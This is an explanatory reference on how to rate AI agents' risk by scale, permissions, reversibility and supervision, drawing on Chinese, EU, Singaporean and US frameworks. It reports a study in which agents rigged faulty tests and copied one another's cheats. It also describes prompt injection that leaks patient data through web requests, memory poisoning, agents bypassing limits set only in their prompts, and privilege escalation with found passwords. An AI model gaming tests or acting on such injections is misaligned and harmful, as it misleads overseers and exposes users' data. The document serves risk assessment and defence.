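China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, treats scale as a separate factor in rating risk. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls for grading risks by application scenario, level of intelligence, scale of application and similar dimensions, and then matching countermeasures to the grade. TC260 drafted the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China and released it on 14 September 2026, according to a notice on Xinhua's website (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

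The application scenario roughly combines what this reference calls the deployment sector with the particular use. The level of intelligence is how capable and autonomous a system is, and the scale of application is how widely people use it. The grocery agent is used by a huge number of people in a mild scenario, while the medication agent is used by very few in a sensitive one. The framework's statement of principle gives no weights for the three dimensions, so it doesn't determine which agent should get the higher grade. But an assessor who follows it can't rate the grocery agent on its sector alone.

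The three dimensions come from the previous version, 2.0. The first version, in 2024, mentioned grading AI systems only as a concept. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, version 2.0 introduced risk grading in September 2025 and named five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Version 3.0 has its own appendix on grading principles, so companies can't assume that these labels still apply.

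The clearest change in version 3.0 is its attention to agents. The framework now lists the risks of agents and of embodied AI (robots and other machines that AI controls) under separate headings, and it includes a risk management framework specifically for agents, which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) highlights in its comparison of national approaches. In an interview with the state broadcaster 央视新闻 (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained that regulators used to deal mainly with real-world behaviour and information that people had brought online, whereas what agents do online now affects the physical world.

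How widely an agent's effects spread matters when assessing its risk. For example, an agent that cancels a delivery affects a driver, a warehouse and a customer who may never have heard of the agent.

The framework is non-binding guidance. Wen called it a ruler that regulators can measure companies against, and suggested that companies that follow it voluntarily will earn their customers' trust. 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), another report from the broadcaster, describes version 3.0 as placing more emphasis than its predecessors on grading risks and on measures that companies can carry out. A researcher at a state institute told the broadcaster that assessment should combine companies' own evaluations, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators.

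The grading system will matter more once it becomes a technical standard. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) called the 2025 version "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic" and noted that it left regulators in each sector to adapt the system. But they expected China to turn such guidance into standards quickly. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading.

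TC260 published a draft of that standard on 15 July 2026, two months before version 3.0. According to China Briefing, a publication of the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, the draft classifies an application by its scenario, task and capabilities, then uses the probability and severity of harm to assign it one of five levels: low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major. Such standards are usually voluntary, but Chinese regulators often use them as a benchmark when enforcing binding laws, and state-owned companies may require them in tenders.

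Both versions of the framework name scale of application, but China Briefing's summary of the draft does not list it among the three grounds for classification. Scale could still count towards severity if assessors treat a failure that affects millions as severe. If they instead judge severity by the harm to each victim, the grocery agent would get a low grade however many customers it has. The final standard should specify which meaning applies.

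### Counting users under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act quantifies reach for general-purpose models but not for agents. A credit-scoring agent is high-risk under Annex III whether it scores fifty people or five million.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", whose providers have extra duties. A model belongs to the class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and must consider the criteria in Annex XIII when it does so.

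Two of those criteria concern the number of users. One is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach. The Act presumes this once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The other is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold. The remaining criteria concern the model itself, including its size, training data, autonomy and access to tools. Reaching 10,000 business users therefore counts towards designation, but the Commission still has to decide whether to put the model in the class.

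A headcount is practical because a provider knows how many accounts it has and an authority can check the figure without predicting what might go wrong. A fixed threshold also treats providers alike and leaves them less room to argue than a phrase such as "significant reach."

The threshold for business users is less convincing as a measure of how many people a failure could hurt. Suppose 10,000 florists use one model to write captions for their photographs, while three large banks use another to screen all their customers' payments. Only the florists' model meets the threshold, even though a fault in it would just produce some odd captions, while a fault in the banks' model could freeze the accounts of millions of people.

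The people an agent affects are often not its users. When a recruiter uses an agent to rank job applicants, the agent may wrongly reject some of them. Likewise, the medication agent's patients are not its users if only their doctors have accounts. Registration is also a problem for models that anyone can download, because someone who runs a copy on their own computer may never register with the provider.

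Counting users gives each one equal weight, even though one account may belong to a person who asked a single question and another to a company that runs a thousand agents continuously. The count also does not show whether users have an alternative. A hospital that could not switch to another model is more exposed than ten thousand businesses that could switch within an hour.

Still, the Act uses the count only to help decide which models deserve closer attention, and the count is reasonable for that purpose. Copying the threshold into a rating for agents would be a mistake. To measure an agent's reach, an assessor should count the people it acts on as well as those who instruct it, and ask how many tasks it performs for them, how many copies receive the same update, and what people would do if it stopped. The deployer can usually answer these questions better than the provider, who may see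 only one account.

The Act's definition of systemic risk is broader than the user criteria. It includes harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread "at scale across the value chain". User counts don't measure how far a failure would spread this way, because that depends on how systems are connected.

### Spread from one agent to others

Failures can spread among agents in at least three ways. Copies of an agent may share a fault, as in the update example. One agent may pass a bad result to another that accepts it, as in Mohanty's hypothetical bank, where the credit agent relied on the verification agent. An agent may also imitate another agent's behavior.

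The third route has some of the best experimental evidence. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether agents pick up cheating from one another. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid fixed each experiment's design and analysis in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests. One test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and required them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the bad test or report the test. An agent cheated if it made the bad test pass, for example by writing code that recognised the test's input and returned the wrong answer the test expected.

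In Vaid's experiments, only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which listed each teammate's previous code and labelled it "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to copy, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated with an empty record and without the sentence.

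In one experiment, rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 submitted cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", went on to cheat. The likely reason is that the agents could learn a working method from the record, whatever its label.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' previous code. Every network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 planted agents that always submitted honest code. None of the submissions had an "accepted" label. On the first of two programming problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those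 without one.

The planted cheater probably didn't cause all the cheating. It had only six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 unplanted agents in each network, so most of the first 11% must have had another reason to cheat. Seeing honest agents fail may be one reason. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the bad test, compared with none that saw an empty record. The comparison between 44% and 2% is also weaker evidence of imitation than the team experiments, because Vaid randomly chose which agents were next to the planted cheater, but not which agents had other cheating neighbours.

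The effect also varied with the problem and the model. On the second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the bad test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A single accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 17% to 58% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

The study does not show how much harm this kind of spread causes outside the experiments. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they don't show how often one would arise in a company's own team of agents. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and the study measured whether an agent broke a rule, not whether anyone lost money or got hurt. Multiplying the 44% by the number of agents in a hospital would not reliably estimate how many would copy a dosing error, because a wrong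 dose that no faulty test rewards may not spread at all.

The results show that testing one agent alone can miss a risk that appears in a group. A company that tested GPT-5.6 Luna by itself would have measured a cheating rate of 7%, but its team of agents might have cheated in nearly every task after one bad example. The company could not have predicted this from the number of users, because a single programmer can run the whole team.

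TC260's framework describes a similar danger in embodied AI, where one faulty unit in an automated warehouse, drone swarm or production line can set off cascading failures and turn a local fault into a systemic one. It separately groups the risks of agents under four headings, which are identity and permissions, planning, tool use, and memory. Vaid's experiments are a reason to look for cascades among software agents too, particularly where they share a record.

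The connections between agents also affect how far a failure can spread. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the bad test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. Warnings were far less effective once a cheat was labelled "accepted" in the record: 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label. Separating agents also reduced cheating. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Two companies could therefore run the same agents for the same number of customers and face different risks if one lets all its agents read a common record and the other starts each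 task afresh.

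## What the agent is able to do

An agent can pay a supplier or delete a folder only if someone has given it access to the bank account or the folder. Because of this access, the agent that pays a company's invoices can do serious damage, even though it serves one customer and its work is not on the EU AI Act's high-risk list.

### Reading, writing and transacting

The most basic distinction is between reading and writing. An agent that can write to a database can change or delete its records, while one that can only read it cannot. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote for companies that deploy agents, treats this distinction as part of an agent's "action-space", the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow.

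Transacting is a kind of writing that commits someone else, such as paying an invoice, booking a room or accepting a contract. It deserves its own rating because the other party may act on it at once. If an agent enters the wrong quantity in a stock list, an employee can correct it, but if the agent orders that quantity from a supplier, the company may owe the money before anyone checks the list.

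An agent's risk depends as much on the systems it can reach as on the actions it can take. An agent may work only in a sandbox (an isolated environment that can't affect other systems), or it may also reach a company's internal systems or outside services. A computer-use agent is hard to place on this scale because its main tool is a whole computer with a browser. It can click and type wherever a person could, so its reach depends partly on which accounts are logged in.

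The number of tools an agent has is a poor measure of what it can do. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* points out that one connection to the code-hosting site GitHub lets an agent both read proposed changes and commit code, while four competing search tools give it much the same ability.

Persistent memory can prolong the effects of a mistake or an attack. An agent can keep a customer's health details after a task ends and reveal them to someone else a month later. Attackers can also plant false information in an agent's memory, a technique known as memory poisoning. If a fraudulent email leads a purchasing agent to record that a supplier has changed its bank account, the agent may keep paying the fraudster long after someone has deleted the email.

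An agent that directs other agents can have more power than its own permissions suggest. Suppose a support agent can't issue refunds but can request them from a billing agent. Unless the billing agent checks each request, the support agent can issue refunds in practice. If agents can't get around their limits this way, dividing work among them can reduce risk, because a company can give each one only the permissions its part requires. IMDA recommends several narrow agents over a single "all-powerful" one.

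### Capability and permission

An agent's capability depends mostly on its model, while its permissions depend on the accounts, tools and access rights its deployer grants. For example, a model may be able to write a correct payment order, but it can't pay anyone without access to a bank account.

The risk of giving a weak model broad permissions is easy to overlook. A company might give an agent full rights over its live customer database and see no harm in it, because the model can't use most of them. When the provider replaces the model with a better one, the agent can do much more, although nobody at the company has changed a setting.

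The GovTech capability framework defines capabilities as the actions that a system can carry out by itself "over the tools and resources it has access to". This definition covers both skill and access, so a model with the skill to delete files but no access to any lacks the file-management capability. The definition works well for rating a whole system, but an assessor should still record permissions separately, because a deployer can withdraw a permission in minutes but usually can't retrain the model.

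An assessor should rate what the system lets an agent do, whatever the agent's instructions are. An agent told not to delete anything may still be able to do so. In a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people control through chat applications such as Telegram and Slack, IMDA advises companies to enforce human approval through the system itself where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a limit that exists only in its prompt.

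A skilled agent may also gain access that nobody meant to give it. If it can search files and run code, it might find a password that an employee left in a script and use it to log in to another system. The GovTech capability framework lists this kind of privilege escalation as a security hazard.

Autonomy is separate from both capability and permission. IMDA illustrates how it differs from action-space with four versions of a software engineering agent:

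| | Less autonomy | More autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Smaller action-space** | Sees lists of files but needs approval to open one | Searches and reads any file, but can't change files or reach external systems |
| **Larger action-space** | Browses the web and changes files, with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure | Browses the web, writes code, tests it and deploys it alone |

Action authority is a firmer basis for rating inherent risk than autonomy is. If employees start approving every request without reading it, an agent that needs approval to change files can make any change it requests. An agent that can read any file on its own still can't change one until someone grants it write access.

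### Reversibility

Reversibility is whether someone can undo the effects of an action, and how much money or effort that takes. An agent can move a meeting it scheduled for the wrong day, but it can't make a customer forget a document it emailed by mistake. Contracts and sales are also hard to undo, because another party can hold the company to them.

An undo function only helps if someone notices the mistake in time. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, d the chance that someone notices in time, r the cost of undoing the action, and L the loss if nobody does. The expected loss per action is

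p × [d × r + (1 − d) × L].

Suppose 1% of an agent's file deletions are wrong, restoring a file from a backup costs €100, and losing it costs €50,000. If the company notices 90% of the wrong deletions before the backup expires, it loses about €51 per deletion on average. If it notices only half, it loses about €250, almost five times as much with the same agent and the same backup. Without a backup, it loses €500.

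Dayos, a Singapore automation company whose experience IMDA describes, used reversibility to decide what an agent could do with internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted the requests into three groups:

| Dayos's label | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent does |
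|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Acts once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| Tier 2 | 30% | Accounting updates, failed connections between systems | Finds the cause and proposes a fix, but acts only if an engineer approves |
| Tier 3 | 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions, releases of live software | Nothing |

The case study treats Tier 1 mistakes as correctable without lasting damage because every Tier 1 action is reversible, but this is doubtful for password resets. If the agent resets an employee's password for an impostor, a second reset secures the account but doesn't recover the data the impostor has copied. The tiers are also hard to separate, since granting an access request normally changes someone's permissions, which is Tier 3 work. Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error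 rate, so it is weak evidence that actions are assigned to the right tiers.

### What raises impact and likelihood

Reversibility is one of nine factors that IMDA suggests companies consider before they deploy an agent. Singapore's digital ministry announced the first version of the framework at Davos on 22 January 2026 (as MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) records). Version 1.5, which IMDA published in May and updated in June, draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. Its additions include the last two factors in this table:

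| Factor | What it raises | Higher-risk example | Lower-risk example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and use | Impact | Carries out financial transactions | Summarises internal meetings |
| Sensitive data | Impact | Uses customers' personal data | Uses public information |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Writes to a database | Only reads it |
| Reversibility | Impact | Emails people outside the company | Schedules meetings |
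| External systems | Both | Browses the open web | Searches an internal knowledge base |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Uses its own judgement at every step | Follows a set procedure |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy | Extracts action points from a transcript |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | Comes from a vendor that reveals little about it | Built and maintained in-house |
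| System complexity | Likelihood | Several agents hand work to one another | One agent works through a fixed sequence |

Access to external systems affects both the likelihood of harm and its severity because data travels in both directions. A web page can contain hidden instructions for the agent to do something its user never asked for, an attack known as prompt injection. The company's data can also leave through the same connection. If web access doubles both the likelihood and the severity of harm, the expected harm quadruples. IMDA recommends finding such paths through taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data could move through the system.

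Other factors could also affect both impact and likelihood. Autonomy makes errors more likely, and an agent that works unsupervised all night may do more damage before anyone stops it. A wide choice of tools increases the possible damage and gives the agent more chances to pick the wrong one. The division between impact and likelihood is best used as a checklist. IMDA describes its factors as non-exhaustive and gives them no weights, so two companies could consider the same factors and still disagree about the risk level.

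### From capability to control

The GovTech capability framework is more prescriptive, because it links each function to particular risks and each risk to particular safeguards. A company starts by listing the parts of its system. These include components, such as the model and its memory, and design choices, such as access controls and monitoring. They also include any of 13 capabilities that the system has:

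| Group | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Cognitive | Planning; delegating to other agents; choosing tools |
| Interaction | Conversing; handling images, audio or video; issuing official communications; making business transactions; searching the internet; using a computer; using other software interfaces |
| Operational | Running code; managing files and data; managing systems |

The company then considers how each part could fail. The agent may perform badly, an attacker may manipulate it, or one of its tools may malfunction. Each failure can lead to one or more of nine types of hazard, such as a data breach, a discriminatory decision or harm to a user. For example, an agent that manages data might fail by overwhelming a database with repeated queries, which would disrupt the application.

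These combinations go into a risk register, the organisation's reference list of what could go wrong. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* suggests including only risks that academic research or industry cases support. This keeps out far-fetched entries, but an organisation that follows the advice strictly will miss a new risk until someone has documented it.

Next, the company rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. The suggested criteria for impact are the domain, the use, the sensitivity of the data and how critical the system is. They don't include reversibility, so an assessor would have to add it. The company sets a minimum score for impact and another for likelihood, and a risk needs explicit treatment only if it reaches both.

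Finally, the register matches each relevant risk to controls. The company must adopt Level 0 controls unchanged and should adopt or adapt Level 1 controls. Level 2 controls are recommendations for high-risk systems. The company must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* applies the method to two hypothetical systems. Researcher searches the web and compiles reports, and Vibe Coder builds simple web applications for people who can't program.

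| | Researcher | Vibe Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 3 | 7 |
| Risks to assess | 38 | 48 |
| Minimum impact score | 3 | 3 |
| Minimum likelihood score | 4 | 3 |
| Relevant risks | 10 | 25 |

A malicious website could manipulate Researcher. The example rates this risk 4 for impact, because the harm could extend beyond the system, and 5 for likelihood, because attackers have already done it and need no access to the system. Both scores are high enough that the company needs controls, such as a filter for web content. Researcher's ten relevant risks lead to 17 controls in all.

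Vibe Coder has twice as many risks from its capabilities as Researcher. If both agents have the same risks from components and design, their totals of 48 and 38 imply 28 shared risks, with capabilities adding 20 for Vibe Coder and 10 for Researcher. Most of the register would then be the same for both.

The numbers of relevant risks are harder to compare. A risk with a score of 3 for both impact and likelihood counts as relevant for Vibe Coder but not for Researcher, because Vibe Coder's owner is more cautious. Some of the gap between 10 and 25 therefore comes from the owners' different attitudes to risk. A company comparing its own agents should use the same minimum scores for all of them.

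The scores are also subjective. Vibe Coder's risk of deleting files gets a likelihood of 4 out of 5 because a similar coding tool has done it, but the accompanying explanation describes such failures as "relatively rare". Another assessor could reasonably score the likelihood as 2, and the company would not have to treat the risk.

### Consequences and sophistication

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance for US bank examiners on 4 November 2026 that focuses on consequences. It covers what the OCC now calls "Super Intelligence". The term comes from a recent executive order and replaces "artificial intelligence". It doesn't mean that a system outperforms people.

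According to the OCC, how a bank classifies a use of AI may depend on its potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" and the degree of human oversight, rather than on how advanced the technology is. Transfer of agency appears to mean how much power to act the bank gives the system. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent authorized to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

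The simple agent might be a few lines of code that top up an account whenever its balance falls below a fixed amount. A misplaced decimal point could make it transfer $100,000 instead of $10,000, repeatedly, until someone notices. The advanced model might write a memo with a false figure, but no money moves until an employee reads and uses the memo. A rating by sector couldn't separate the two systems because both work in the same bank, and a rating by the power of the model would wrongly rank the advanced model as riskier.

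The comparison holds only if employees review the drafts before using them. If they paste them unread into loan decisions, the drafting model has more influence than its permissions would indicate. Sophistication still affects the likelihood of harm. A better model usually makes fewer mistakes, but it may also be better at getting around restrictions.

Human oversight is a more awkward basis for classification because it is a safeguard. A US bank could give a payment agent a lower rating because an employee approves each transfer, but that would be a rating of residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. The EU AI Act doesn't allow ratings to be lowered this way for the uses it lists.

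*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists further factors a bank might consider, including reversibility, data sensitivity, the scope of permissions and links to other systems. A bank may also treat the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of its attack surface, the points an attacker could exploit. On this view, a permission adds risk even if the agent never uses it. For example, an agent that only checks balances but could also make transfers is an attractive target for a thief.

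The guidance is for examiners and, as Morrison Foerster notes, creates no enforceable requirements for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the guidance includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers, and examiners should adapt their work to a bank's size and complexity. Examiners are still likely to question a bank that can't explain why its payment agent has a lower risk rating than its drafting tool.

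### Whether more functions mean more risk

The OCC's example seems to conflict with the claim in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* that systems with more capabilities are "inherently riskier". Comparing two hypothetical agents at a clinic can test this claim. The deletion agent's only function is to permanently erase patient records, including backups, once the legal retention period ends. The research agent can read every record, email, calendar and web page, but can't edit anything or send messages.

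If the deletion agent misreads a date, it may erase the file of a patient who is still in treatment, and the doctor may lose the only record of a dangerous allergy. If the research agent makes the same mistake, it gives the doctor a wrong summary, which the doctor can check against the file. The deletion agent is more dangerous here, even though it has far fewer functions.

The research agent can leak patient data even though its access to the clinic's records is read-only. To open a web page, it has to send a request to an outside server, and the address in that request can contain text. A malicious page could include an instruction to open an address on the attacker's server that contains a patient's diagnosis. If the agent complied, the attacker would have the diagnosis and nobody could take it back. An agent that can read 50,000 records could disclose many of them this way, which might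 be worse than wrongly deleting one.

The clinic could close this path by cutting off the agent's access to either the web or patient records. Each function is much safer without the other. The GovTech capability framework notes that capabilities can interact to create risks that remain after a company has applied its controls. Its register is not well suited to finding these risks, because each entry starts from a single element. The 13 capabilities form 78 pairs, and someone would have to check which of them are dangerous.

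Adding a function to an agent can't make its worst possible action less harmful, because the agent can still do everything it could before. But it can reduce the expected harm. For example, an invoice agent becomes safer if it can look up a supplier's bank details before paying. Comparing two agents is straightforward only when one can do everything the other can, which isn't true of the clinic's two agents.

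The GovTech method would rate the deletion agent's mistake separately, rather than rank the agent by counting its capabilities, and would probably give the mistake the maximum impact of 5. The method's minimum scores are a bigger problem. With a minimum of 3 for likelihood, wrongful deletions rare enough to score 2 need no explicit treatment, however severe they are. A company could fix this by requiring treatment for any irreversible harm with an impact of 5, whatever its likelihood.

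### The tools agents use

The distinction between reading and acting is becoming more important in practice. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected them from public servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to tools. An automated classifier sorted them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent.

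To estimate use, Stein counted downloads for 3,854 of the servers, which offer 42,498 tools. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over the period. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. Software and IT work accounted for 67% of published tools and 90% of downloads.

A test based only on whether an agent can act would therefore put more than half of this activity in its stricter class. Much of it is probably easy to undo, since programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files, but some actions in software work are hard to undo. Stein cites cases in which deployed agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. A useful rating has to distinguish an edit to a draft program from a command to a live system, even when the same tool can do both.

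Stein also graded the stakes of each tool using O\*NET, a US government database of occupations that scores how much the decisions in a job matter, from 0 to 100. Tools for jobs that score below 50 count as low-stakes, those for jobs from 50 to 75 as medium-stakes, and those for jobs above 75 as high-stakes. Software testing is low-stakes, building websites is medium-stakes, and executing financial trades is high-stakes. Most action tools support medium-stakes work, but tools for financial transactions are growing fast.

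This measure is useful for tracking trends across thousands of tools, but it is too coarse for rating a single agent. It assigns scores by occupation, so a harmless tool used in an important job can score higher than a destructive tool used in a less important one. Another of Stein's measures grades how much a tool widens what an agent can do. It ranks a tool that controls the mouse above one that only sends cryptocurrency. That ranking is correct for range, but a cryptocurrency payment can cause immediate and irreversible loss, as Stein acknowledges. An assessor would need both measures, plus a separate judgement of reversibility.

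The 65% figure is a share of downloads, and a developer can download a tool without letting an agent use it. The data also leave out the private tools that companies build for their own systems, which may give agents many of their most consequential permissions. Banks, for instance, have little reason to publish the software that connects an agent to their payment systems.

Public tools can still give regulators some warning, and Stein tested this kind of monitoring with the UK's financial authorities. An unofficial tool that connected agents to Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered its own in Claude and eight months before OpenAI did in ChatGPT. The warning may become harder to use as the number of tools grows. AI helped write 6% of new tool servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026, so the supply of new functions for agents depends less on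 how fast people can program.

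## How people direct and supervise the agent

How people direct and supervise an agent is the hardest of the four factors to judge from outside, because so much depends on what people do once they have the product. Two companies can give the same agent the same permissions and still run different risks if an employee at one reads each request before approving it while an employee at the other approves requests without reading them.

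### Surface, role and control

"Interface" can mean three things, which an assessor should record separately. The surface is where a person interacts with the agent, such as a chat window, a browser or a phone. A background service may have almost no surface beyond an occasional email. The user role is the work left to the person, which ranges from doing most of the task to only watching. Control is the person's practical ability to change what happens.

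Suppose three employees order office supplies through the same browser agent, and each must confirm every purchase, so they share a surface and a role. The first reads the basket and the price. The second confirms between meetings on a phone that shows only the total. The third has confirmed 500 orders without finding a mistake and no longer checks them. Only the first employee has much control over what the company buys.

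To control an action, a person must know about it, understand it, have time to respond and have a way to stop it. If any of these is missing, the others are of little use. An agent that takes 40 steps a minute might display every step and have a working stop button, but nobody can read the steps in time. Even if each of the four conditions holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the person can prevent only about 66% of mistakes.

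### Chat, browser and workflow agents

The most careful sorting of agents by surface comes from Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They started with 95 candidates and kept 30 general-purpose products that were publicly available at the end of 2025 and needed little setup. Each agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and to change things on a computer. It also needed some sign of importance, such as a developer worth at least $1 billion. The researchers then grouped the agents by how people mainly use them:

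| Type | Agents | Examples | Main surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat application with tools | 12 | ChatGPT Agent, Manus AI, Claude Code | A conversation in which the user requests a task |
| Browser-based agent | 5 | Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas, ByteDance Agent TARS | A browser or computer that the agent operates |
| Enterprise workflow agent | 13 | Microsoft Copilot Studio, ServiceNow Agent | A business platform where staff build automated processes |

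The boundaries between the types are a little arbitrary. Claude Code counts as a chat application, although it runs in a terminal (a window for typed commands) and can do a great deal to the computer it runs on. Agents that run directly on a phone or desktop count as browser-based, but a chatbot that can only search the web does not, because it mostly retrieves and summarises information.

Staufer and colleagues see higher risks in browser-based agents because these agents can run in the background, start in response to events, and make transactions directly. A traveller might tell such an agent to buy a ticket when the price falls below €100. If the price drops at 3 a.m. because the airline has switched the route to a distant airport, the agent may buy the ticket while the traveller is asleep.

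None of these features is unique to browsers. A workflow agent that starts when an invoice arrives and then pays it also runs in the background, responds to an event and makes a transaction. A browser agent has wider reach because it can use any site where its user has logged in. Assessors should therefore look for the three features in any agent, whatever its interface. The higher rating is a judgement about design, not a finding about accidents, because the researchers relied on public documents and product demos and did not test the agents' behaviour.

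With enterprise agents, "the user" may be several people. One employee builds the workflow and decides what the agent may do. Another starts it by filling in a form and may not know that an agent is involved. A manager receives the result. The builder has plenty of control before the agent runs and perhaps none while it is running, so a single rating for user control would be misleading.

Outsiders often cannot find out how much supervision a product allows. The Index has 45 fields for each agent, including its approval requirements, monitoring and emergency stops, and the researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. The gaps were worst for safety, where 135 of 240 entries had no public information. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Most of the agents also don't disclose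 by default that they are AI, so someone who receives an agent's email may not know to check it more carefully.

### Five roles for the user

The Index describes autonomy with a scale that Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed in *Levels of autonomy for AI agents*. The scale grades an agent by the role left to its user, who can be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A "consultant" is a user whom the agent consults.

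The travel agent from the start of this reference can illustrate all five. An airline has cancelled a flight, and the traveller must reach Madrid by tonight:

| Level | User role | How the traveller gets a new flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Searches for flights, has the agent compare three of them, then books one personally |
| 2 | Collaborator | Agrees a plan with the agent and shares out the steps; the agent checks flights while the traveller calls the hotel |
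| 3 | Consultant | Answers when the agent wants to know whether an early arrival matters more than a low price; the agent does the rest |
| 4 | Approver | Confirms the payment for a flight that the agent has chosen |
| 5 | Observer | Can follow the agent's progress and stop it, but the agent buys the ticket without asking |

The agent could have the same access to the traveller's email and credit card in all five rows, but the traveller's chance of catching a mistake differs. If the agent misreads the date and picks a flight for tomorrow, the operator will probably notice while booking. The approver will notice if the confirmation screen shows the date and the traveller reads it. The consultant may never see the date, because the agent asked only about price and arrival time.

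For this mistake, a level 3 agent could therefore be riskier than a level 4 agent. The scale ranks agents by how much of the work the person does, which is only loosely related to how many errors the person catches. To judge how many errors the person catches, an assessor has to look at what the agent shows the person and when.

To enter the Index, an agent had to reach at least level 2, where "user and agent collaboratively plan, delegate, and execute". But many products can work at several levels, depending on their settings. The coding tool Cursor, for instance, has an auto-run setting that lets the agent approve its own actions. A programmer who switches it on goes from approver to observer. An autonomy level therefore describes an agent in a particular configuration, so a company that records a product's level should also record its settings.

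### Decisions reserved for the person

China's Implementation Opinions of May 2026 classify decisions rather than agents. Point 6, in the translation by Geopolitechs, calls for clear boundaries between decisions reserved exclusively for the user, those that require the user's authorisation, and those the agent may take alone. An agent can face all three kinds in a single task. The travel agent might compare fares on its own and need authorisation to buy a ticket, while only the traveller could decide to cancel the trip.

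Giving the traveller a role for each action is often more precise than giving them one role for the whole task. The traveller can be an observer while the agent compares fares and an approver when it pays. This also lets a company reserve the strictest treatment for the actions that could do the most damage.

The Opinions do not assign specific decisions to the three groups. Geopolitechs lists the questions this leaves for product designers, such as whether an agent may place orders, delete files, email customers, submit government forms or approve loans. Until regulators or standards bodies answer them, two companies following the same policy could put the same payment in different groups.

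The policy also doesn't specify how long an authorisation lasts. A traveller might authorise one ticket, or every ticket under €300 until further notice. With the longer authorisation, the agent decides alone whether to buy each ticket below the price limit. Many people will prefer this because it saves them trouble. A rating should count those purchases as the agent's own decisions, even though the user agreed to them in advance.

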